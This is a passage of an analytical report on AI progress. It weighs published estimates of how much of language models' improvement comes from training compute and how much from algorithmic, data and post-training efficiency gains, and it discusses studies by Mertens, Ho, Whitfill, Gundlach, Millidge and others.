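To study the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compared the best-scoring models from the first and last periods in their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The corrected score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, while training compute rose about 5,000x, from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 FLOP. Better methods contributed a 7.5x gain. On a log scale, compute therefore accounted for about 81% of the two factors' combined growth (3.7 of 4.58 orders of magnitude).

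The table gives their full division in log-odds and a comparison of small models, which has very different results. The parts may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Contribution to the change in score | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Methods that developers share | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| The developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
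| The individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90% of how high the best models score. The share was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. They estimate that the increase in compute between these two models would by itself have raised the score by more than it actually rose, but GPT-4.5 did worse than a typical OpenAI model with that much compute.

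This result depends heavily on the compute figure for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has not published. Mertens and colleagues used an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai. Epoch AI's model database puts GPT-4.5 at 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, about 19 times lower. If Epoch's figure is right and the rest of the regression stays the same, compute grew about 260x and contributed 1.9 log-odds instead of 2.9. Most of the −1.3 for the individual model would also disappear, because overestimating GPT-4.5's compute makes the model look inefficient.

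Mertens and colleagues recognised the problem and repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates. The best late model was then the Chinese model DeepSeek V3, which used about 80 times the compute of Llama 2 70B. Compute contributed 1.5 log-odds and shared methods contributed 0.7. They emphasise that compute was still the larger factor, but its share of the combined contribution had fallen to about 68%.

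A bigger problem is that Llama 2 70B was well behind the frontier when Meta released it in July 2023. GPT-4 had come out in March with about 26 times as much training compute. At a growth rate of 4x to 5x a year, frontier compute would have risen 9- to 13-fold in the 19 months between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, far less than 5,000-fold. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-4.5 used ten times the compute of GPT-4. If shared methods contributed a 7.5x gain, a tenfold increase in compute would account for a little over half of the combined progress. Compute clearly mattered a great deal in this period, but 80 to 90% is probably too high an estimate of its share of progress at the frontier.

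Their estimate for shared methods is close to the older one. A 7.5x gain over the roughly 1.6 years between the middle of the first period and the middle of the last is about 3.4x a year. The studies differ mostly in how much compute growth they compare with that gain.

The 7.5x estimate is also uncertain. Changing the estimated effect of compute by one standard error (0.192) in either direction changes the gain from shared methods to 14x or 5x. For the 61 largest models from major developers, the regression gives a weaker effect of compute and a slightly stronger effect of the release period, which together imply a gain of about 51x. Compute would then account for only 68% of the progress, even if it grew 5,000x. This sample is small, but it is the closest to the frontier.

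Nearly all the shared improvement came between the first period and the second, which ended in June 2024. The estimates show none after that, even though the best models had started to improve faster around then. This could be noise, or it could be because Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, for which they had no data on inference compute. When they included these models, compute remained the largest factor at the frontier, but its share fell.

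Mertens and colleagues estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, a standard approximation for one training run. This leaves out the inference compute that reasoning models use, failed experiments, and the computation that produced any synthetic training data. For distilled models, it also leaves out the compute used for the larger model. For fine-tuned models (existing models that someone has trained further), they often had to use the original model's token count. They traced 770 of the models on the leaderboard that supplied most of their data to 211 originals, so the 809 models represent far fewer separate pre-training runs.

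Finally, the data stop in March 2025, so they don't include GPT-5, which probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Methods would probably account for more of the progress in a longer series, at least if it included reasoning models.

### Small models and catching up

The second comparison in the table is between the smallest models from major developers that scored at least 15%. Google's Flan-UL2 took 10^23.1 FLOP to reach that score, and Nvidia's later Minitron 4B took 10^21.4, about 50 times less. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold. Shared methods and the developer's own methods contributed about equally, while compute's contribution was negative.

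The reversal follows from how the comparison was set up. The score stayed almost the same while compute fell, so better methods must have made up for the missing compute. At the frontier, developers use every better method and also more compute, and in these data compute grew faster than methods improved. The same technical progress can therefore explain most of the fall in the compute needed for an old capability but only a modest part of the rise in the best score.

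Catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an existing capability, is distinct from frontier progress, which is how much further new methods take the most capable models. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) poses the problem as a choice between asking how much less compute the algorithms of 2024 would need to match those of 2020 and asking how much more the algorithms of 2020 would need to match those of 2024. The answers differ if the benefit of any new method depends on how much compute is used.

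Catching up is also easier because a developer who is behind can distil the leading model. So an 8,000-fold fall in the cost of a 15% score doesn't mean the same methods would multiply a frontier model's effective compute by 8,000.

Even for catching up to a given level of performance, the estimated compute savings depend on the level chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu re-examined Hernandez and Brown's 2020 estimate for image recognition and found that it could vary about tenfold depending on whether the target was easy or hard. Early models can reach an easy target with a bit more compute, so later methods don't seem to save much. But the old methods might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, or might not be able to reach it at all.

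In explaining why AI has improved faster, frontier progress matters more than reductions in the compute needed to match earlier capabilities. It is harder to measure because hardly anyone trains a very large model with outdated methods. Most published rates of progress come from models that matched an earlier capability with less compute, or from equations that assume the saving is the same at every scale.

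### Why later estimates are higher

Estimates from newer models are mostly well above 3x a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to put 179 models on one scale, then related capability to training compute:

C = k ln F + b

Capability can be modelled as C = k ln(F) + b, where C is capability, F is training compute, k is the effect of compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in a family share their algorithms and data, so the larger ones do better because of their extra compute. The average k was 0.168. Calculated for every model, b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models, excluding those classed as distilled. The yearly efficiency gain is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x.

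Each family had only four models, and the estimate depends heavily on the choice of family. Llama 2 alone gives 4x a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20x, with an overall range from 1x to 50x. The central estimate rises to 9x if the trend follows the models with the best methods for their time instead of the most capable ones. As a check, Ho, Denain and their co-authors directly measured how fast the compute needed to reach each of ten bands of capability had fallen. The median was about 10x a year, but individual bands ranged from 2x to 400x, and the researchers consider this approach quite unreliable.

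The highest estimate comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and explicitly measures catching up. For each level of a benchmark index, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with record-low training compute. The median of these lines is 16x a year, and an average that gives some levels more weight on subjective grounds is 60x, so the choice of average changes the result nearly fourfold. The author expected about 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

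These estimates are higher than 3x for several reasons. They are based on benchmarks instead of text prediction, so they include at least some of the gains from post-training. Developers also choose training data to suit the tasks that benchmarks measure, which raises scores more than it improves the prediction of Wikipedia articles. Some of that gain is real progress, but some may only help models pass the tests. Reasoning models also use extra compute at inference, which can inflate the estimates. Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 and 2025 studies, thinks methods may also have improved faster in recent years.

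Rates of progress calculated over short time spans can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. The two companies had just made different choices about how much compute to use. Treating the difference as a month of progress would imply a fivefold gain every month, or a gain of about 244 million times (5^12) in a year. Less extreme versions of this mistake are harder to spot when a trend line passes through only three or four models.

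In Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026, Ho reviewed the published estimates and found that their error bars ran from about 1.1x to 300x a year. His own guess, which is meant to include post-training, is 10x a year, with a range of 2x to 50x. He thinks the true rate is at least several-fold, mainly because different approaches all allow for fast progress and individual cases fit it. For example, OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, an older knowledge test, which suggests a gain of 2x to 5x a year.

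*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three published halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. Two are for the cost of training a model and the other is for the cost of running one. There is no particular reason why these should match, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if all three measured the same rate.

Epoch AI seems not to have published a newer estimate. Its running list of work on the subject, *AI software progress*, shows none after February 2026. The number in *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) is the revenue growth of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the article doesn't revise any of these rates.

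The table converts the central estimates into shares of the growth in effective compute. It uses a growth rate of 4x a year for training compute, about the rate from GPT-4 to Grok 4. MIRI's rates are for catching up, so they probably overstate the role of methods at the frontier.

| Estimate | Models and measure | Yearly efficiency gain | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023, text prediction | 2.7x | 58% |
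| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025, MMLU-Pro, shared methods only | about 3.4x | 53% |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Many benchmarks, most capable models | 6x | 44% |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Many benchmarks, models with the best methods | 9x | 39% |
| Epoch AI newsletter | Personal best guess | 10x | 38% |
| MIRI, median | 2023–2025, catching up | 16x | 33% |
| MIRI, weighted average | 2023–2025, catching up | 60x | 25% |

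### When compute and methods go together

More basically, all these shares could be wrong because the 2024 study assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date. That is clearly false, and *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that the assumption can badly distort the result.

Suppose one laboratory has ten times as much training data as another and also has better methods. Its model will be better for both reasons, but researchers who assume the methods are equal will attribute the whole advantage to the data. They will then overestimate the effect of scaling and credit better methods with too little of the improvement over time. If well-equipped laboratories also tend to have the best methods, as seems likely, studies that assume equal methods underestimate efficiency progress.

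The bias can also run the other way. Whitfill imagines that Anthropic has methods good enough to beat xAI with much less data. If Anthropic only wants the leading model, it has no reason to use more. Models trained on little data would then perform surprisingly well, so researchers would underestimate the effect of scaling and attribute too much of the progress to better methods.

Whitfill infers the direction of the bias by comparing estimates of β, the exponent for data in the scaling law. Experiments that keep the algorithms fixed, and so avoid the problem, give about 0.37, while the 2024 study gives about 0.04. The study's estimate of efficiency progress has β in the denominator, so a value nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. If this applied to the whole estimate, it would fall from 2.7x a year to about 1.1x, and compute's share would rise from 58% to about 93%.

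Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 study attributes the gap to the size of the models in its data. But even a moderate correlation between data and the quality of methods can distort the estimate of progress. Whitfill ran a simulation with the study's real dataset sizes and dates, and set the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The standard approach found only 16.5% when the correlation was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume. Ho accepts the objection and calls it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his paper.

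The newer studies deal with part of the problem. Mertens and colleagues include a separate term for each major developer, which removes any lasting advantage that one company has over another, but doesn't help if a company improves its methods while buying more chips. The 2025 study avoids the bias in k by comparing models within a family, but this leaves it with only 12 models. When the researchers used all the models with known compute instead, k rose from 0.168 to 0.22 and the estimated efficiency gain fell to between 2.7x and 3.5x a year. They had expected this, because models with more compute also tend to have better methods. This suggests that estimates from data on recent models understate efficiency progress, while Whitfill's comparison suggests the opposite for the older data.

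More observations of the same kind won't show how much compute and methods each contribute, because developers will keep choosing the two together. Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers set the compute or the algorithms themselves. Researchers could also look for an event that changed how much compute laboratories had without affecting the quality of their methods.

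## What the efficiency gains consist of

The statistical studies measure efficiency progress as the improvement left over after accounting for training compute, so they can't identify the inventions behind it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used the kind of controlled experiment that Whitfill recommends to look for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They traced most of the gain they could explain to two changes. Both came before ChatGPT, and both save more compute in larger training runs.

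### Testing the small improvements

Gundlach and colleagues measure a method by its compute-equivalent gain. If a model needs compute C to reach a certain loss with the old method and C / f(C) with the new one, the gain is f(C). Earlier studies mostly used a single number for each method, but writing the gain as a function of C lets it vary with scale.

One study started with a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most of the newer components gave gains well below 2x. The largest gain, 1.87x, came from moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, to an earlier point in each layer. The AdamW optimiser gave 1.67x over plain gradient descent, a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44x, and a newer activation function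 gave 1.17x. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than a 5% difference.

Combining these improvements yields less than the product of their separate gains. Multiplying the gains from each change between an LSTM (the standard recurrent network before the Transformer) and a modern Transformer predicts a 21.7x gain, but Gundlach and colleagues found only 7.9x when they compared the two complete designs. For four changes made since 2017, multiplication predicts 3.55x, but the measured gain was 1.33x. The researchers attribute the gap to components working best with others of their own generation. An estimate that multiplies a long list of published improvements is therefore probably too high.

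The 7.9x gain applies to tiny training runs of about 10^15 FLOP. Other studies suggest perhaps 3x for better datasets, 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 2x for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Even if all these gains multiplied together, the total would be about 76x, nearly 300 times smaller than the 22,000x that Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain.

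### Gains that grow with compute

They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for Transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. In each case the best loss for a given amount of compute followed a power law:

L − 1.9 = A / C^α

Here L is the loss, C is training compute, and 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α determines how fast the rest, the avoidable loss, falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's advantage widens with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to bring the avoidable loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. At the compute levels of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, the extrapolated gain is about 77x. The two exponents imply that the gain grows by a factor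 of about 2.4 each time the Transformer's compute grows tenfold.

A Transformer with 2017-style components had a scaling exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern Transformer's. Later changes to the Transformer gave a small, roughly constant saving, whereas the move from LSTMs to Transformers changed the exponent.

The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any increase in compute (C) on the model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and data only as C^0.27. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla and found that parameters and data should grow about equally. According to a formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, switching to the newer advice saves little compute in small runs but much more in large ones, about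 1.2x at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7x at 1.3 × 10^22, and 18x at 10^24. These figures assume that developers had been following Kaplan's advice, which is unclear for many models.

Gundlach and colleagues put these pieces together for a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the level that the long-run trend for notable models gives for 2023. (GPT-4 used about 1,600 times more.) They account for a gain of 3,360x over an LSTM:

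| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7x | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6x | 12% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. The reconstructed total falls short of 22,000x by a factor of 6.5, and the gap might be due to better data, untested innovations, or errors in the exponents. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930x, and some commentary still uses that figure.

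### How spending can look like invention

The measured rate of efficiency improvement can depend on the baseline. Suppose a developer adopts a modern mixture-of-experts Transformer and then changes only its training compute, raising it 4.1x a year, the historical trend for notable models. If the baseline is an LSTM, the developer's efficiency improves by about 63% a year, or 31-fold over seven years, because the gap between the two designs widens as compute grows. There is no improvement relative to an ordinary Transformer, since the advantage stays at 2x. Gundlach and colleagues calculated both rates for the same sequence of models.

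All of this developer's progress in those seven years came from larger training runs, and nobody invented anything. Growth accounting with the LSTM baseline would still attribute 26% of the progress to better methods and only 74% to compute.

It is less clear that the statistical studies make this mistake. In a comment on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, one reader points out that Ho and colleagues had many models from after 2018, with varying dates and amounts of compute. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the regression should find no progress. That is correct in principle but, as the reader acknowledges, newer models also tend to be larger, so the data can barely separate the effect of being newer from the effect of being larger. Ho wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that much of the measured gain could come from scaling up a handful of old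 innovations.

I would be wrong to treat the 3,360x as a measurement, though.

The largest models in the experiments took roughly 10^17 FLOP to train, so the 2023 figure is an extrapolation over about five orders of magnitude. To test how sensitive the total is to this extrapolation, Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while holding fixed the loss measured at 10^16 FLOP. The total then ranged from 485x to 35,860x. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it, so their large share is a more reliable result than the total.

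Developers spent years learning to scale Transformers, but very little research exists on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might improve LSTMs at large sizes and shrink the gap between the two. In a similar case, researchers long considered plain gradient descent much worse than newer optimisers for training Transformers, until others found settings that nearly eliminated the difference.

Other evidence suggests the scale-dependent share could be even larger. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts models as a constant 2x gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates 7x at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20x at 10^20. The studies disagree widely about the size, but if either is right, part of the "everything else" in the table belongs with the scale-dependent changes.

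### The case for better data

Gundlach and colleagues kept the training data fixed and measured loss, so their experiments can't show how much better data raises benchmark scores. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. He bases this on his experience in the field and says he offers no detailed evidence.

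Millidge's main example compares two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's older Llama 2. They have nearly the same architecture and training setup, but Qwen3 performs far better. Millidge attributes this almost entirely to Qwen3's data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks that people test. Llama 2 was trained mostly on web pages that happened to contain some mathematics and code. It may well retain more about obscure material such as forum posts from 2008, but people don't test for that. Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic (machine-written) mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

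Developers can improve training data by filtering out poor web pages, having a model write new text, or paying doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers. They also build reinforcement-learning environments, such as copies of popular websites in which a model can practise tasks. Distillation is another way to produce training data. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and took 3% of the compute to train, not counting the compute used to train the original.

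Millidge suggested training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see which change helps more. Patel and Han (2026) ran a version of this test in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They chose one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. The oldest pair was GPT-2's recipe with OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest was the recipe of OLMo-2, an open model, with UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered collection from the wider web. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

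Better data gave a 12.0x gain in compute efficiency over the six years, and better recipes gave 3.7x. Patel and Han describe the two effects as mostly independent, since adding them explains 88% of the variation in scores. But multiplying the two gains gives 44x, while the combined gain was 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the whole period. As in the LSTM experiments, multiplying the separate gains overstates the gain from using both.

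The result supports Millidge for small models on easy tests, but it may not hold at the frontier. Junk in the training data does more harm to a small model, which has less capacity. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so developers of large models have to repeat it many times. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped less as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. Recipe improvements could instead help more as compute grows. Patel and Han note that many of them mattered because they kept large training runs stable or made them fast enough to be practical, benefits that barely show up in a test with small models. The choice of benchmark also affects the result. The Pile, a dataset that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests were mostly English multiple-choice questions.

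Better data helps to explain the higher rates measured on benchmarks, and scale-dependent methods help to explain the older estimate based on loss, so the two explanations don't really compete. A co-author of the Gundlach paper makes a related point in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress linkpost*, a forum discussion of Millidge's essay, saying that the paper concerns loss and does not claim that data fills the remaining gap or explains capability more broadly.

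### What developers spend on data

Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each have yearly revenue of around $1 billion, most of it from large AI developers. He thinks it plausible that this spending grows 3x to 4x a year, about as fast as spending on compute, but says he lacks the data to claim it.

*Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (Weinberg and Hornstein, 2026) gives more recent figures for Mercor, a company founded in 2023 that hires experts to improve models' answers. It reports gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from makers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. Qiezi (2026) reports in the Chinese outlet Zhidongxi that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, so most of the money buys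 human work. Investors expect this spending to grow. In November, Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

Mercor's half-year revenue was about 3.4 times its average half-year revenue in 2025. That fits Millidge's guess, but Mercor is one young company and may be growing at its rivals' expense. Model makers paid it about $560 million in that half-year, which is small next to the nearly $9 billion that Anthropic alone spent on computing. Total spending on data is larger, because developers also use other suppliers and build datasets themselves. Epoch AI puts the data-related costs of OpenAI and Anthropic, including reinforcement-learning environments, in the billions.

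None of these figures measures how much the models improved. Developers presumably wouldn't keep paying for data that didn't help, but they might pay a lot for a modest improvement in a skill that customers want.

### Byrnes's classification

Steven Byrnes sorts the gains into five kinds in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He wrote the essay quickly and says he is not an expert on training language models, but his categories help show which gains can keep growing.

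| Kind of progress | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Mixture of experts, better optimisers | Probably under 10x since 2018, apart from the well-tuned Transformer itself |
| Longer context | Attention methods that need less memory | Very important, but no figure |
| Optimisation for particular hardware | Faster code, lower-precision arithmetic | Perhaps 20x over a hasty first version, with a ceiling |
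| Data | Expert work, synthetic data, distillation | Important, but no figure for training |
| Changes that efficiency doesn't capture | RLHF, reasoning models, tools | No figure |

Hardware optimisation has a ceiling because a chip can't exceed its peak speed. Much of the effort only prevents efficiency losses as clusters grow. In published figures that one reader collected, large training runs from 2019 to 2025 used between 30% and 55% of their chips' peak speed, with no strong upward trend.

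Estimates of efficiency gains risk counting some hardware gains twice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated in 2025 that better methods raised efficiency about 4x a year. Byrnes suspects that this figure includes work that merely makes new hardware usable. Suppose a company buys more chips and its utilisation falls from 60% to 40% because the chips have to exchange more data. Its engineers then bring utilisation back to 60%. The company could call this a 1.5x improvement in technique, but an outside analyst has already counted the extra chips as if utilisation had never fallen. Byrnes can't tell how much of Amodei's estimate comes from such work.

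As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests the reduction could break down into 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from optimisation and 8x from better data. He chose these numbers to show that his account can fit the total, so they aren't independent evidence for his account.

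The most detailed objection is that the field has produced far more than the six innovations Gundlach and colleagues tested. One reader lists many others from recent Chinese models and says that one of them, the Muon optimiser, is worth about 2x by itself. A co-author replied that the paper covers only innovations up to mid-2023, which excludes many of these. Byrnes raised his estimate for learning algorithms after the discussion. The list is a good reason to think that progress continued after 2023, but the experiments on combined gains suggest that the gains from all its items can't simply be multiplied together.

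The same reader cites DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher as evidence of large gains without distillation or purchased data. Gopher matched two openly published model families from 2023 on a common-sense test, using about a tenth of their compute. Byrnes replies that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books. He may be right, but nobody has separated the two explanations.

Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason that the computation needed to run a model of a given quality has been falling about 3x a year. A reader objected that distillation should give only a one-off gain, since small models afterwards improve only as fast as the large ones they learn from. Byrnes replied that if one developer distils an older large model into a small one with 100 billion parameters, another may be able to distil a newer, better model into one with 40 billion and get the same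 performance. The computation needed for a given capability can then keep falling as long as the large models keep improving, so these efficiency gains depend partly on spending on frontier models.

The line between data and algorithms isn't always clear either. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks made new kinds of practice tasks much more useful, so there may be no single answer to whether the method or the tasks caused the improvement.

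### How much of this depended on funding

If most of the efficiency gains come from scale-dependent methods, some of the progress that the growth accounts credit to technique also required ever larger training budgets. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the same inventions yield a total gain of only about 20x at 10^16 FLOP, compared with 3,360x at the 2023 level. Money can also help researchers notice such methods. Byrnes suggests that the mistake in Kaplan's advice lasted until 2022 because it made little difference in smaller runs and finding it took a series of very expensive ones.

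This is good evidence that better techniques depended on money, but much weaker evidence that they depended on public attention. The Transformer dates from 2017 and the Chinchilla result from March 2022, so attention to ChatGPT can't have produced either. It could only have helped pay for the larger runs in which both are most valuable. If training compute had grown 3x a year instead of 4.1x, the apparent efficiency gain over LSTMs in the earlier example would have been about 46% a year instead of 63%. Whether attention made such a difference depends on whether it kept training compute on its trend, which is unresolved.

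These older scale-dependent methods also don't explain why progress sped up. When compute grows at a steady rate, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows at a steady rate too. A faster pace would require faster growth in compute or a new method that benefits more from scale. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning for reasoning may be such a method, but says there is no conclusive evidence.

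Purchased data fits the timing better than scale-dependent methods do. Spending on it appears to have grown quickly in 2025 and 2026, and Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over a year in which training compute grew little, which better data explains more easily. But the best experiment on data, by Patel and Han, did not test purchased data. Most of the datasets they compared were different selections from the same public web archive, and none tested expert work or synthetic data. Their 12x gain came largely from choosing better among pages that were already free. Measuring what purchased data contributes would require training otherwise identical models with and without it, at several scales, and only the developers who own the data can do that.

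## Techniques that get more capability out of a trained model

Better data and better network designs mostly save compute during pre-training, but developers can also improve a model afterwards, and for years this took little compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed such techniques from before the first reasoning models. Most of them raised benchmark scores more than a 5x increase in training compute would have, and some more than a 20x increase would have. Any extra training typically took less than 1% of the compute used to train the original model.

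### Measuring a technique in training compute

Davidson and colleagues measured each technique by its compute-equivalent gain, mostly using benchmark scores instead of loss. If a model with training compute C scores p* with the technique, they estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the technique would need to reach p*. The gain is C′ / C.

The estimates rely on existing results rather than new experiments. Most come from published papers in which a small model that used the technique beat a larger model that didn't. The gain must then be at least the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's, so many of the estimates are lower bounds.

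The estimates are rough, and some biases push them up. Researchers who invent a technique may test it where it works best. A large gain can also just mean that more training compute hardly helps on that benchmark. Extra training compute tends to improve a model at many things, whereas a technique with a gain of 5x may help with only one kind of task.

### Prompts that ask for written reasoning

The easiest technique is to put a few solved examples in the prompt. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with examples beat the 175-billion-parameter version without them, a gain equivalent to making the model more than 26 times larger. On two other benchmarks, the gain was only about 2x.

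Chain-of-thought prompting adds written reasoning to the examples in a prompt, which leads the model to write out its own reasoning before it answers. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can do little computation on a word problem if it has to answer straight away. Writing out the steps allows more computation, and each step can use the results of earlier ones. The technique requires no retraining, but the output can be about ten times longer, which makes each answer up to ten times as expensive.

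On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, this kind of prompt improved the score of Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version did. Both models had trained on the same amount of text, so Davidson and colleagues estimated that the gain was equivalent to using about 9x more training compute. They think this estimate is too high, because the larger PaLM had too little training data for its size, and they found smaller gains with newer models.

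### Instruction tuning and RLHF

A pre-trained model continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, in three steps:

1. People wrote about 13,000 examples of good responses, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This is instruction tuning.
2. People compared several responses to the same instruction. OpenAI used their choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response a person would prefer.
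3. GPT-3 produced new responses, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning adjusted GPT-3 towards responses with high scores.

All this took about 0.3% of GPT-3's pre-training compute. Yet human raters preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which took about 130 times as much compute to pre-train.

Davidson and colleagues give a total gain of more than 3,900x, the product of 30x for instruction tuning and 130x for RLHF. The models in the comparison differed only about 130-fold in size, so 3,900x is an extrapolation. The test also favoured InstructGPT, because raters judged the same quality that the reward model had learned to reward. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on many standard language benchmarks, but the small InstructGPT beat the large GPT-3 on one test of truthfulness and two of summarising.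 RLHF seems mainly to have made the model more useful to people who type instructions, as ChatGPT's users later did.

### Tools and scaffolding

To use a tool, a model writes a request, such as a search query or a sum, in a fixed format. Ordinary software recognises the request, runs the tool and inserts the result into the text, and the model continues writing. Developers can teach a model to do this by fine-tuning it on examples. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to use a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar using about 0.1% as much compute as its pre-training. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which was trained with about 20 times as much compute, on factual knowledge, arithmetic and questions about dates. Access to a translator did not make Toolformer much better at translation.

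WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned on about 6,200 demonstrations of people answering questions with a web browser. Training on eight times as many demonstrations improved its answers more than a 13-fold increase in model size did. The fine-tuning took about 0.01% of the pre-training compute.

Scaffolding is a program that calls a model many times and passes information between the calls. The program may run the code the model writes and return the error messages, keep notes for later, and ask the model to split a task into parts. One such program, LATS, has the model propose several actions at each point, tries them out and continues from the most promising. With LATS, GPT-3.5 did better on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, than GPT-4 did with a simple prompt. GPT-4 was trained with about ten times as much compute as GPT-3.5, but LATS multiplied the inference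 compute for each task by about 80.

A compute-equivalent gain makes no sense for some agents. Researchers have connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment and had it carry out chemical experiments, which a model that only outputs text can't do however much training it has had.

### Choosing among many samples

Developers usually run a language model with some randomness, so it gives different answers to the same question. This lets them collect many answers and pick one. The simplest method is to pick the most common answer. Another is to train a verifier, a model that estimates how likely an answer is to be correct, and pick the answer it rates highest.

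OpenAI trained such a verifier in 2021. A version of GPT-3 attempted 7,500 maths problems 100 times each, and OpenAI fine-tuned a copy to predict which attempts reached the right answer. For each new problem, the system generated 100 solutions and submitted the one the verifier rated highest. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier beat a 175-billion-parameter model without one, a gain of more than 26x. Training the verifier took about 0.05% of the original training compute, but generating each answer took about 200 times as much compute as before.

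A later version was trained on labels from people who had checked each step of the solutions, which gave a further gain of about 8x. The extra computing was negligible, but the 800,000 labels probably took thousands of hours to produce.

For programming problems, the developer can run candidate programs on tests. DeepMind's AlphaCode generated thousands of programs for each problem, discarded those that failed the example tests and submitted ten of the rest. A 300-million-parameter model with a million samples beat a 9-billion-parameter model with a thousand. In this case, taking 1,000 times as many samples helped more than using 100 times as much training compute.

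### Why the gains don't multiply

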